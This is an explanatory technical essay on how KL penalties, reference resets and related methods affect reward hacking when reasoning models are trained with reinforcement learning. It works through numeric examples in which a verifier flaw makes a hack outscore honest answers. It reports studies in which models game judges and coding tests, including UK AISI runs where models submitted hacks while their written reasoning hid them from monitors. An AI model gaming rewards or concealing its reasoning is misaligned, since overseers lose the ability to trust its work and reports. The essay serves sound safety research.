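# Alternatives to a Fixed KL Penalty for Limiting Reward Hacking in Long Reasoning RL

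## What a fixed KL anchor does and how reward hacking is measured

Reinforcement learning (RL) scores a system's attempts at a task and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers now use it to build reasoning models, which are language models that write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. The score only approximates what the developers want. A program that checks a final number against an answer key gives a lucky guess the same score as a sound derivation, and a language model that grades essays may favour long ones. Reward hacking means raising the score in ways that do not improve, or that harm, what the score is meant to measure.

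A common safeguard keeps the model near its starting point. Developers freeze a copy of the initial model, measure how far the trained model has moved from it, and subtract a multiple of that distance from the training objective. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, so the subtracted term is called the KL penalty. If the frozen copy and the multiplier stay the same for the whole run, the penalty is a fixed KL anchor. Many long training runs have since weakened, moved or removed this anchor and used other methods in its place. Whether those methods limit reward hacking or only keep training stable depends on what the anchor did.

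### From prompt to update

In RL, the language model is called a policy, meaning a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt. In each training step, the policy samples several responses, including their reasoning, to each prompt in a batch. A verifier (a program or another model) then gives every response a reward. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward responses more probable, and the next step samples from the adjusted policy.

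*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes such a run at the Chinese company DeepSeek. Each step sampled 16 responses to each of 32 questions, 512 in all. Fixed rules determined the reward, with one part for a correct final answer and another for the required format.

Their algorithm was GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which most of the recipes below also use in some form. GRPO scores a response against the other responses to the same prompt:

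advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of 16 responses are correct and earn 1, while the other 12 earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one. Now suppose one of the four successes is a hack that earns 1.5 because of a flaw in the verifier. Its advantage is about 2.4, against 1.4 for each correct response, so the update pushes harder toward the hack, because the advantage depends only on the rewards and not on how a response earned them.

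*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that when a reward function gives most of a group of responses the same score, GRPO's advantages shrink toward zero, regardless of how many of those responses are wrong. Separately from the KL penalty, GRPO also clips its updates, which limits how far one round can usefully move a probability.

People call this kind of training "long-horizon" either because it runs for many steps or because each response is long. DeepSeek's first reasoning model, R1-Zero, trained for 10,400 steps. Guo and colleagues capped its responses at 32,768 tokens (word fragments) for the first 8,200 steps and at 65,536 afterwards. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, reasoning responses averaged more than 10,000 tokens during RL. Both kinds of length cause problems for a fixed anchor,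 for different reasons.

### The penalised objective and its optimum

With the penalty included, training maximises

J = average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

The reference policy is a frozen copy of the initial model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. To estimate the KL term, one samples responses from the current policy and averages the difference between each response's log probability under the policy and under the reference. The unit is the nat if the logarithms are natural. Because the samples come from the policy, the term grows when the policy puts probability where the reference had little. At β = 0, the objective no longer depends on the initial model, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the model could then forget what it knew before.

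For β above zero, the best possible policy has an exact form:

optimal probability = reference probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

Z is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training, Lambert derives the result by taking the logarithm of the formula and substituting it into the KL divergence between the policy and the optimal policy, which gives −J/β plus a constant. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so J is highest exactly when the policy equals the formula. Lambert calls this optimal policy the "reward-tilted reference", meaning the initial model with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward.

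A small example shows what β buys. For some prompt, the initial model gives a correct answer with probability 0.30 and a hack with probability 0.01. The correct answer earns 1.0 and the hack, which exploits the verifier, earns 1.5. At the optimum the odds of hack to correct answer are

(0.01 / 0.30) × exp(0.5 / β)

At β = 0.5 the exponential is about 2.7 and the odds of the hack against the correct answer are about 0.09, so the correct answer remains roughly eleven times as likely. At β = 0.1 the exponential is about 148 and the odds are about 5 to 1 in favour of the hack. The switch happens near β = 0.15. The KL penalty explains why. Putting all probability on the hack gives a KL divergence of ln(1/0.01), about 4.6 nats, while putting it all on the correct answer gives about 1.2. The hack's penalty is therefore larger by 3.4β, which is 1.7 at β = 0.5 and 0.34 at β = 0.1. Its extra reward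 of 0.5 is well below the first figure and above the second.

The penalty protects against hacks that the initial model rarely produced, as long as the extra reward for hacking is small compared with β. It does much less when the verifier cannot tell the honest answer from the hack. If both earn 1.0, the exponentials cancel and the odds stay at 1 to 30 for every β above zero, so the penalty only preserves the initial model's ratio of honest to dishonest answers. At β = 0, any mixture of the two scores equally well, and the final mixture depends on accidents of training. The formula describes the end point of unlimited optimisation, and real runs stop well short of it.

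The β values in published recipes are not directly comparable with the one in this example. GRPO divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, which in the group of 16 above more than doubles the weight of the reward relative to the penalty. The form of the penalty also varies. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) gives the gradients for the main algorithms. For the plain objective, the push against a response grows with the logarithm of the ratio between policy and reference. It is about 2.3β when the response is ten times as likely under the policy as under the reference, and 4.6β at a hundred times. GRPO usually estimates the KL term with a different formula, which makes the push on a token β × (1 − reference probability / policy probability). This is 0.9β at ten times and 0.99β at a hundred, and it never exceeds β. The push therefore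 hardly increases once a token has become much more likely than it was under the reference, which matters if the token is part of a hack.

Some papers use β for something other than the weight on a KL penalty toward the initial model. In the GRPO baseline of *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), β = 0.04 weights a KL penalty toward the recent policy snapshot that generated the samples, because those experiments train from scratch and have no separate initial model. In *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a large model from the Chinese company Z.ai, β = 2 bounds the mismatch between the software that generates responses and the software that trains on them, rather than weighting a KL penalty.

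### Why long runs strain the anchor

The KL divergence of a whole response is the sum of the divergences at its tokens. A drift of 0.01 nats per token reflects only a slight preference for some words over others, but it adds up to 2 nats over a 200-token chat reply and 80 nats over 8,000 tokens of reasoning. If β were 0.05 and applied to the total, the penalty would be 0.1 points for the chat reply and 4 points for the reasoning trace, which exceeds the reward of 1 for a correct answer. Lowering β to 0.001 would reduce the trace's penalty to 0.08. But the penalty for the 3.4 nats that separated the hack from the correct answer in the example would then be only 0.0034, far less than the hack's half point of reward. A single coefficient can't penalize the few nats needed to adopt a hack more heavily per nat than harmless style changes over thousands of tokens, because the total includes both.

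Where an algorithm applies the penalty also matters. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the algorithm from which GRPO descends, subtracts a penalty from the reward at every token. Since RL maximises the sum of rewards, every extra token with some drift lowers the total. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the preprint version of DeepSeek's article, describes this as a drawback of PPO because it may implicitly penalise length and stop responses from growing. This mattered to DeepSeek because R1-Zero improved while its responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. GRPO adds the KL term to the loss separately, so a response does not get a lower advantage simply for being long.

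Long training causes a different problem. An initial model that has never reasoned at length is a reasonable reference for the first few hundred updates. After thousands, the policy may do things the initial model almost never did, including what the developers were training it to do. The DeepSeek preprint reports that the policy can move far from the initial reference over thousands of steps, so the team periodically replaced the reference with the latest policy (every 400 steps, according to Guo and colleagues).

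Wang and colleagues summarise experiments with chat assistants that Bai and colleagues at Anthropic ran in 2022, in which reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model. At that rate, doubling the gain in reward requires four times the KL divergence. Those runs stayed fairly close to the initial policy, and the same relation may not hold for a reasoning model after 10,000 steps. Even so, a fixed limit on KL divergence will eventually limit how much the model can learn.

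### Who has dropped the penalty

According to Lambert, Ziegler and colleagues (2019), who first applied RL from human preferences to language models, used an adaptive KL coefficient β instead of a fixed one. They set a target KL, and at each step a controller raised β if KL was above the target and lowered it if KL was below. Practitioners later moved to a small constant β, and many reasoning recipes then dropped the KL penalty.

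Developers give varied reasons for removing the KL penalty. The stated aim in the GLM-5 report is "to accelerate RL improvement". *Empowering RepoQA-Agent based on Reinforcement Learning Driven by Monte-carlo Tree Search* (2025), which trains an agent to answer questions about code repositories, drops the penalty to avoid constraining the diversity of responses and to allow more exploration. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which trains a model for advanced science and mathematics questions, drops it because the policy and a reference model did not both fit in memory on the team's two H100 processors. Lambert adds that Moonshot AI's Kimi models, from K2 to K3, train without a KL penalty or a reference policy.

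None of these is a claim about reward hacking, but the Olmo 3 team does make one. They say that removing the KL penalty is common practice, allows less restricted updates, and does not lead to over-optimisation or unstable training. This would be important if it held generally, but it appears as one line in a list of changes to GRPO, without a comparison against an independent score. The missing comparison matters because not all of Olmo 3's rewards came from answer keys and test cases. About a fifth of the RL prompts for its reasoning models were general chat, where a language model graded the responses, and such a grader is much easier to fool than an answer key.

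Lambert offers a more general argument that the penalty is less needed with verifiable rewards, because they are much less prone to over-optimisation than learned reward models. This seems right for arithmetic with a known answer, but the argument becomes weaker as developers extend RL to tasks that only a judge model can score, or to code whose tests cover only part of the intended behaviour. He also reports that in TMax, a recipe he co-authored for agents that work in a computer terminal, a small KL penalty made training collapse less severe but lowered the reward, and the final recipe set β to zero. Lower reward can mean that the policy learned less or that it hacked less, and the reward curve alone does not show which. The same ambiguity applies to any claim that removing the penalty speeds up "improvement".

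Other recipes keep the KL penalty. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, from September 2026, still penalises distance to the frozen initial model. DeepSeek kept the penalty with a coefficient of 0.001, but its reference model moved during training, so the anchor was no longer fixed. *Target Policy Optimization* keeps the penalty for stability, because without it GRPO collapsed on tasks where reward was rare and came only at the end, and errors grew during training. *ARMOR* (2026) resumes a run that has begun to over-optimise and finds that standard KL penalties are not enough to reverse the problem. Lambert argues that in training with many rounds of tool use, drift from the policy that generated the samples now causes more failures than drift from the initial model, which is why newer methods target the former.

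### How researchers measure reward hacking

The basic method compares the proxy reward, which training uses, with a gold score, a stronger measure of quality that training never uses, such as a better judge model, hidden tests, or human ratings. The experimenter saves checkpoints (copies of the model) during the run, samples responses from each, and scores the same responses both ways. While the policy is really improving, both scores rise. If the proxy reward keeps rising after the gold score has flattened or begun to fall, the extra reward no longer reflects better quality, and the point where the scores diverge shows when hacking took over. To test a safeguard, the experimenter repeats the run with it and checks whether the scores diverge later or the gold score ends up higher.

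In an early experiment, Bai and colleagues split their human preference data in half and trained a separate preference model on each half to predict which response people would prefer. They then trained policies against one model and evaluated them on the other. Wang and colleagues report that the two scores agreed early in training but diverged at high reward, where the model used for training scored the policy higher than the other did. Larger preference models were considerably more robust.

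A gold score is not ground truth. In this design, both preference models learned from the same pool of human raters, so they could share errors. If the raters liked confident answers regardless of accuracy, both models would have learned that preference, and a policy exploiting it would have scored well on both. Comparing the two scores exposes only the errors that the gold model doesn't share. A gap is therefore good evidence of hacking, but the absence of one is reassuring only to the extent that the gold model's errors are independent of the first model's.

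Most published RL results don't measure reward hacking, but they report things that are easy to mistake for evidence about it, such as training stability. Lambert shows a GRPO run on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with β = 0, in which reward climbs over about a million episodes while the KL divergence rises and then wanders. He calls this a healthy shape, and the run was stable. But a policy that has found a dependable exploit can produce the same smooth curve, because optimisation reinforces any high-reward response, including a hack. A collapsed run doesn't imply hacking either, since the failures in *Target Policy Optimization* were failures to learn the task.

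Benchmark scores come closer to measuring real ability, because they use problems outside the training set. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and exploiting the checker is a very implausible explanation for that gain. But a benchmark graded by the same kind of checker used in training has the same gaps. Its score can also rise while the model gets worse, or hacks the reward, in ways the benchmark doesn't test. R1-Zero's mathematics improved, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. Neither the reward rules nor the AIME scored readability.

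DeepSeek encountered reward hacking while using a KL penalty. The team had kept learned reward models out of the reasoning tasks because they had seen policies exploit them in large-scale RL, but they had no rule to use instead for general helpfulness. The second RL stage of R1 ran for 1,700 steps and kept most settings of the first, including the KL coefficient of 0.001 and the replacement of the reference model every 400 steps. Guo and colleagues used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 steps because they found that more steps with them may lead to reward hacking. Because the penalty was so light and its reference moved, this is weak evidence of how a heavier, truly fixed anchor would have done against the same reward model.

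## The fixed KL penalty tested with judge rewards and coding tasks

DeepSeek's experience can't show whether a stronger, truly fixed KL penalty would have prevented the hacking. A direct test repeats the same run at several values of β and compares the gold scores. Researchers at OpenAI ran such a test in 2022, and a team from Meta and Yale repeated it with newer models in 2026.

### Reward models and early stopping

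Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when RL optimizes a policy heavily against a learned reward model. Because human ratings would have cost too much, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained policies with PPO against the proxies and used the 6-billion-parameter model to compute the gold score.

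The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy reward kept climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, this formula fitted the RL runs well:

gold score = d × (a − b × ln d)

Here a and b are fitted constants, and the initial policy scores zero. By this formula, the score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at d = exp(a/b), which is e (about 2.7) times the distance. KL divergence is d squared, so a run has lost its whole gain once its KL divergence reaches about 7.4 times the value at the peak. Without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. If that held throughout, a run that peaked at step 1,000 would lose its whole gain by about step 2,700. Larger proxy models had a smaller b, which made the peak higher and moved it to a larger d.

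Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty in one set of runs, using a policy and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each. Runs with and without a penalty followed the same curve of gold score against KL divergence from the starting policy, and a heavier penalty only made a run settle at an earlier point on that curve. They therefore compared the penalty to early stopping. Training without a penalty and keeping the checkpoint from the right moment could reach the same gold score.

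The baseline for every substitute in the sections below is therefore the best checkpoint of a run without a penalty. A method that limits reward hacking should reach a higher gold score than that checkpoint. If it only delays the decline, its only benefit is that nobody has to stop the run early. The KL penalty provides little of even that benefit, because choosing β well requires knowing roughly where the gold score peaks, and the proxy reward doesn't show that.

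At any given KL divergence, the penalised runs had a higher proxy reward than the unpenalised ones but the same gold score, so someone who watched only the proxy reward during training would have wrongly concluded that the penalty made learning more efficient. In the discussion of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a forum post with the same title as the paper, Gao (posting as leogao) guessed that penalised runs need many more steps to reach the same KL divergence, and that the extra steps exploit the proxy in some additional way.

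The early-stopping result is less secure than the paper's other results. Gao wrote in the same discussion that it had appeared in other environments, but that some other hyperparameter settings did not produce it. The runs without a KL penalty were also still restrained, because PPO limits how far each update can move from the most recent policy. The team noted that this indirect restraint seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty, but did not know why.

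It is also unclear whether the curves would still overlap in a long reasoning run. The experiments used small GPT-3 models that answered instructions without a long chain of reasoning. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes to a policy raise KL divergence without affecting either score, while a small, targeted change can alter behaviour greatly. Harmless drift adds up over long reasoning traces, so KL divergence could be a much less reliable measure of reward hacking there.

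### The same test with a language-model judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used the same design with different models. Their gold judge, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, scored each response from 0 to 9. They fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to predict those scores and used them as training judges. The largest, Qwen3-14B, gave its score without reasoning first. Fine-tuning raised its agreement with the gold judge from 41.7 to 87.8 on a scale where 100 is perfect.

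That agreement did not prevent reward hacking. The team trained three policies with GRPO against non-reasoning judges of several sizes, for up to 1,200 steps and with no KL penalty. Most of the policies reached the maximum score of 9 from their training judge on held-out prompts. By the end, all of them showed severe reward hacking, with falling scores from the gold judge. Larger judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, much as larger proxy models had in 2022. The agreement figure came from responses written by a pool of other models, and RL moved the policies toward responses unlike those.

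Liu and colleagues then tested a KL penalty by training Llama-3.1-8B against the Qwen3-14B judge with penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The gold judge's scores declined at every weight, showing similar reward hacking. The penalty did worse here than in 2022, when a heavier penalty at least made the gold score settle earlier.

The paper says the policies reached high reward from the training judge when the penalty weight was "larger than 0.01". This may be a slip for "smaller", since a heavier penalty should make high reward harder to reach. If it is a slip, the policies with weights of 0.05 and 0.1 gained less training reward and still hacked. If the sentence is correct as printed, those weights were too light to hold the reward down at all. Either way, the gold scores are evidence against the penalty, but the sentence can't be used to choose a weight.

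GRPO's normalisation may explain part of the failure. Suppose that late in training, the judge's scores for one prompt's responses have a standard deviation of only 0.05 points. Dividing by 0.05 makes each difference 20 times as large, so a KL weight of 0.1 restrains the policy only as much as a weight of 0.005 would with raw scores. The penalty therefore weakens as the policy's scores approach the judge's maximum, when the remaining differences mean least. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation. Their sweep is evidence against weights up to 0.1 in ordinary GRPO, but it doesn't show what a much heavier weight or unnormalised rewards would do.

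The experiment is closer to current practice than the 2022 study, but it is still not a long reasoning run. The policies answered directly, in at most 2,048 tokens, and the KL sweep covered one policy and one judge. The gold judge is also fallible, since policies trained against reasoning judges learned to fool it. This matters little for the KL sweep, where the gold judge's scores fell, because a fooled judge would have hidden the hacking. A KL penalty did help against another judge in an experiment on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

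### Coding tasks and unfaithful reasoning

When tests decide whether code earns reward, a policy can hack by making the tests pass without solving the problem. While reproducing earlier work by Anthropic, a team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, trained models on coding tasks that could be hacked this way. Their first post, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, reported an unexpected effect of the KL penalty. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the institute followed up in June 2026 with *Preliminary investigation*.

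Each model's instructions described the flaws and asked it not to exploit them. The reward depended only on passing the tests, and the team had selected problems that the model solved less than 2% of the time, so hacking was almost the only way to earn reward. The team trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that normally has no KL penalty, and added one with β = 0.02 in some runs.

In the original pair of runs, Olmo-3-32b learned to hack both with and without the penalty. Without the penalty, it reasoned about the hack before using it, but with the penalty, it wrote as though it were trying to solve the problem and then submitted a hack. UK AISI calls such a mismatch between reasoning and output "unfaithful". In the follow-up, which used three random seeds of Olmo-3-32b, the reasoning was consistently less faithful with the penalty. On one seed of Qwen-2.5-32b, nearly 100% of the reasoning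 was unfaithful with the penalty, but about 70% was unfaithful without it, so the penalty isn't the only cause, at least for Qwen.

UK AISI proposes that the KL penalty discourages models from describing the hack in their reasoning. The three available hacks worked on nearly every problem, so a model could use one without thinking it through, and reasoning about it earned no extra reward. The penalty also applies to the reasoning tokens, pulling them toward the initial model's reasoning, which reads like an honest attempt at the problem. The team also considered whether the models had memorised the hacks and no longer needed to reason about them. But Olmo could have memorised them equally well without the penalty, and it kept describing them in those runs.

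A further experiment applied the penalty only to the final code, not to the reasoning. Unfaithfulness fell to about 50%, which supports the explanation but shows that suppression of the reasoning tokens can't be the only cause. In another run, a successful hack earned a reward of 4, and the team subtracted 0.5 whenever a language-model monitor found the reasoning unfaithful. The reasoning became almost fully faithful, but the model kept hacking. The team worries that training against a monitor could teach a model to satisfy the monitor.

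Under the formula for the optimal policy, openly reasoned and silent hacks that earn the same reward keep their initial ratio, so the formula alone does not predict the suppression. But GRPO-style algorithms apply the penalty token by token. This pushes each reasoning token toward what the initial model would probably write at that point, even if innocent reasoning makes the later hack less likely under the initial model and so increases the penalty there. This could be how a penalty on distance from the initial model produces silent hacks that the model rarely wrote, though UK AISI did not test this explanation.

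The penalty made things worse in these runs for developers who read a model's reasoning to catch hacks, because it removed the evidence of hacking from the reasoning without stopping the hacking. However, models that hacked with fully faithful reasoning showed about three times the rate of misaligned behaviour on the team's separate tests. UK AISI suggests that a model may absorb bad behaviour more deeply when it reasons about it openly, in which case easier monitoring would come with more misaligned behaviour.

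Unlike the two judge studies, these experiments trained models that reason before they answer. They are still a poor test of whether a KL penalty reduces the amount of hacking, because the models had so little chance of earning reward honestly. The hacks were also simple and few, and UK AISI argues that a model would have to describe any hack that requires real reasoning. However, the team found that three commercial models could almost always come up with known exploits without reasoning first, so simple hacks may be common enough to matter.

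How far the result applies to deployed models also depends on which developers still use such a penalty. UK AISI names Kimi among the open models whose training includes a KL-type term, but this conflicts with Lambert's account of the recent Kimi models.

### What the penalty preserves

The best recent argument for keeping the model close to a reference model is that training can cause damage the reward doesn't measure. In *CARE-RFT*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on the MATH dataset of competition problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 otherwise. They compared runs with no penalty, the standard KL penalty at β = 0.04, and a modified penalty of their own. Besides mathematics, they tested the models on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of factual questions that people often get wrong, and on unanswerable questions from the SelfAware dataset,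 which a model should answer by admitting it doesn't know.

They also measured calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. They sampled ten answers to each TruthfulQA question and used the share matching the most common answer as the model's confidence. If a model is 90% confident on a group of questions and gets 60% of them right, the gap is 0.3. The calibration error is the average of these gaps across groups, weighted by the number of questions in each group.

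These are the results with GRPO:

| Model and penalty | MATH | TruthfulQA | Admits not knowing | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, before RL | 41.0% | 48.9% | 37.2% | 0.102 |
| 3B, no penalty | 61.0% | 35.0% | 24.9% | 0.210 |
| 3B, standard KL | 51.0% | 48.0% | 35.1% | 0.125 |
| 3B, modified KL | 60.0% | 46.5% | 35.5% | 0.132 |
| 7B, before RL | 49.8% | 56.4% | 51.2% | 0.089 |
| 7B, no penalty | 72.4% | 41.2% | 35.3% | 0.145 |
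| 7B, standard KL | 60.2% | 57.6% | 49.1% | 0.095 |
| 7B, modified KL | 69.9% | 55.7% | 49.5% | 0.086 |

Without a penalty, the models got much better at mathematics but much worse at factual questions. The standard penalty prevented nearly all of the factual damage but also removed about half of the improvement in mathematics. The pattern was the same with DAPO and GSPO, both related to GRPO. The tables give single values without error bars, but a loss of about 14 points on TruthfulQA in both model sizes is unlikely to be due to chance.

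Li and colleagues blame the use of a single final-answer score for every token in a response. A correct answer reinforces any bad steps in the response, and a wrong answer penalises the good ones. To separate the two effects, they trained the 3B model without a KL penalty on either its above-average responses or its below-average ones. The model trained on above-average responses became overconfident and scored 37.9% on TruthfulQA. The other became unsure even of correct answers and fell to 31.0% on TruthfulQA and 29% on MATH, well below where it started. A KL penalty limits both kinds of damage by adding a separate signal at every token.

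They object that the standard penalty's push against a token has no upper limit. If the reference gives a token almost no probability, the push can overwhelm the reward, even when the token begins a useful line of reasoning that the initial model never produced. The objection does not apply to every implementation, because the KL formula that GRPO usually uses already caps this push at β.

The modified penalty measures distance from a blend of the current policy and the reference:

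blend = α × policy + (1 − α) × reference

Li and colleagues set α to 0.8 and prove that the coefficient of the push then never exceeds ln(1/α), about 0.22, before multiplication by β. There is still no limit on how strongly the penalty resists making a token much less likely than it was under the reference. Setting α to 0 gives the ordinary penalty. In the 3B model, accuracy on MATH rose from 51% to 60% as α increased from 0 to 0.8, while TruthfulQA fell only from 48.0% to 46.5%. Both scores were slightly lower at 0.9.

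This tradeoff is good for calibration but may be bad for limiting reward hacking, because the cap lets the policy adopt unfamiliar hacks as easily as unfamiliar reasoning. In the earlier example, the initial probabilities were 0.01 for the hack and 0.30 for the correct answer, and the standard penalty for switching fully to the hack was 3.4β larger than for switching fully to the correct answer. Under the blended penalty with α = 0.8, the two penalties are about 0.22β and 0.15β, a difference of 0.07β. To outweigh the hack's extra half point of reward, β would have to be about 7, compared with about 0.15 under the standard penalty.

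Li and colleagues did not measure reward hacking, and mathematics problems with exact answers left little room for it. Their runs were short, at 700 steps and no more than 2,048 tokens. Their β was 40 times DeepSeek's coefficient, and a penalty as light as DeepSeek's might preserve much less of the initial model's factual accuracy, especially over thousands of steps.

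## NVIDIA's prolonged training run and its reference policy resets

The technical report *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, July 2025) describes how a team at NVIDIA trained a reasoning model for about 2,000 steps with a KL coefficient of β = 0.0001, a tenth of DeepSeek's, and replaced the reference policy several times during the run. The method became known as ProRL, for prolonged reinforcement learning, and it made reference resets familiar in reasoning RL.

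### How a reset works

The KL divergence is zero when training begins, because the policy and the reference are identical, and it grows as the policy learns. The NVIDIA team observed that the KL term could dominate the loss (the quantity that training minimises) and that the policy updates then shrank. Wang and colleagues give the same explanation in their survey and add that training with a fixed reference stalls after a few hundred steps. A reset copies a recent snapshot of the policy into the reference. This returns the KL divergence to about zero and removes the pull toward the old reference, so the policy can change freely until the divergence builds up again.

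The team also cleared the state of the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes. Their optimizer, AdamW, sets the direction and size of each weight's next change using running averages of its past gradients and squared gradients. Clearing these averages removes any momentum left over from a bad stretch of training. It also leaves the first update based on only one gradient, so nearly every weight moves by about the learning rate, however small its gradient. Each reset therefore changed both the reference policy and the optimizer state, and either change could help an unstable run.

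It is not obvious how such a light penalty could dominate the updates. NVIDIA used GRPO's usual KL formula with a coefficient β of 0.0001. If a token has become more likely than it was under the reference, the penalty pushes its probability down with a strength of at most β, while advantages are typically around 1. The push to raise the probability of tokens that have become less likely has no limit, but it matches an advantage of 1 only when the reference gives the token about 10,000 times the policy's probability, and the policy rarely samples such tokens. A few of them could still make the measured KL jump, which would fit the sudden KL spikes the team saw.

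The size of the loss can also mislead. GRPO's advantages average zero within each group, so the reward part of the loss stays near zero even while it changes the policy a great deal. A KL term can exceed it on a chart without controlling the updates. But once a policy stops improving, the gradients from good and bad responses largely cancel, and a weak but steady pull toward the reference could matter then. The team found that β = 0.0001 slowed entropy collapse compared with no penalty, so the penalty had some effect. They did not compare the gradients from the reward and the penalty, which would have tested their explanation directly.

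### The training setup

NVIDIA started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which DeepSeek had already trained to imitate R1's written reasoning, and gave this as a reason to keep a KL penalty. In NVIDIA's view, the arguments for dropping the penalty apply mostly to models that have not yet learned to reason in writing and so have less worth preserving.

The training data covered five families of tasks:

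| Task family | Prompts | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40,000 | 1 for a correct final answer, otherwise 0 |
| Code | 24,000 | Share of test cases passed |
| Science | 25,000 | 1 for a correct answer, otherwise 0 |
| Logic puzzles | 37,000 | Graded score from a checking program |
| Instruction following | 10,000 | Graded score from rule-based checks |

For each prompt, the policy sampled 16 responses of up to about 8,000 tokens at a temperature of 1.2, which makes unlikely tokens somewhat more common than at a temperature of 1. Clipping bounds of 0.2 and 0.4 removed the incentive to push a token's probability below 0.8 times or above 1.4 times its earlier value within one round of updates. The wider upper bound, known as clip-higher, was another measure against entropy collapse.

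Training took about 16,000 GPU hours on 32 H100s, or about three weeks if all of them ran throughout. The report's introduction refers to stable training over "hundreds of thousands of steps", but *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) and NVIDIA's own description of the next version both later put the run at about 2,000 steps. At four gradient updates per step, that is about 8,000 updates.

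### Eight runs

The team divided training into eight consecutive runs and decided when to intervene by watching KL divergence, entropy, response length and scores on a validation set. That set contained problems from AIME 2024, Codeforces (competitive programming), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), IFEval (instruction following) and one kind of logic puzzle. The team usually did a reset when validation scores fell markedly or plateaued.

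Run 1 used every task family except instruction following. Responses first became shorter to fit the 8,000-token limit, then grew again as validation scores improved. Near the end, training became unstable and the scores fell. When the team simply extended the run, the model's Codeforces score dropped sharply. For run 2, they reset the reference policy and the optimizer but kept the other settings, and validation scores began rising again.

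This is the best evidence in the report that a reset helps, because the team changed nothing else in the recipe. But the reset both replaced the reference policy and cleared the optimizer state, so their effects can't be separated. The team also doesn't say whether run 2 continued from weights saved before or after the Codeforces drop. If the weights were from before the drop, that alone would explain part of the recovery.

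In run 3 the team added instruction following and continued training until responses suddenly became much longer. The model was mostly repeating its answers and failing to produce the token that ends a response. A verifier that checks only the final answer still marks such a response correct if the answer is right, so the reward did not discourage the repetition, even if it did not encourage it.

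The team responded in runs 4 and 5 with a termination penalty, which lowered the reward of responses that did not end properly. Responses became modestly shorter, and validation scores later levelled off. NVIDIA's *An In-Depth Walkthrough of ProRLv2 in NeMo RL*, a guide to running the recipe's second version in the company's training software, describes a similar rule. The rule multiplies the reward of any response that reaches the length limit without ending by a coefficient between 0 and 1, which the example configuration sets to 0.

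Suppose 4 of 16 responses are correct and end properly, 4 are correct but run on to the limit, and 8 are wrong. Without the rule, all eight correct responses get an advantage of +1, so training reinforces the runaway ones as strongly as those that end properly. With the coefficient at 0, the four that end properly get about +1.73, and the runaway ones get −0.58, the same as wrong answers. Runaway responses were the clearest case of degenerate behaviour in the run, and the team addressed them by changing the reward.

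Runs 6 and 7 doubled the number of responses per prompt to 32 and included two more resets. Run 8 went back to 16 responses and raised the length limit to about 16,000 tokens, which brought small gains on AIME and larger ones in other domains. From run 3 onward, resets coincided with new data, a new reward or new sampling settings, so the later improvements can't be credited to the resets.

According to the report's summary, the final model improved on the starting model by an average of 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding, 54.8% on logic puzzles, 25.1% in science and 18.1% in instruction following. The detailed results instead give 15.7% for mathematics, 25.9% for science and 22.0% for instruction following, and the report doesn't explain the differences. The figure for logic puzzles overstates the gain in reasoning, because the starting model often put its answers in the wrong kind of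 brackets and scored poorly even on simple arithmetic. The team notes that the trained model did well on these easy tasks but often made no meaningful progress on harder categories.

### Did the resets limit reward hacking?

The NVIDIA team wrote that the KL penalty reduces overfitting to "spurious reward signals", but they did not test this. Their experiments did not track the training reward against a gold score, with or without the penalty, or compare resetting only the reference policy with resetting only the optimizer. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) does test resets in controlled experiments with a learned reward model.

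Most of the rewards were hard to exploit, so the run was a weak test for reward hacking. The instruction-following reward was easier to exploit. A typical prompt asks for a three-paragraph essay about machine learning, but the rules check only the number of paragraphs. A policy could earn full marks for three paragraphs of nonsense, and IFEval would not detect this because it uses the same kind of check. The gain of 18% or 22% therefore doesn't show whether the essays got better, got worse or stayed the same.

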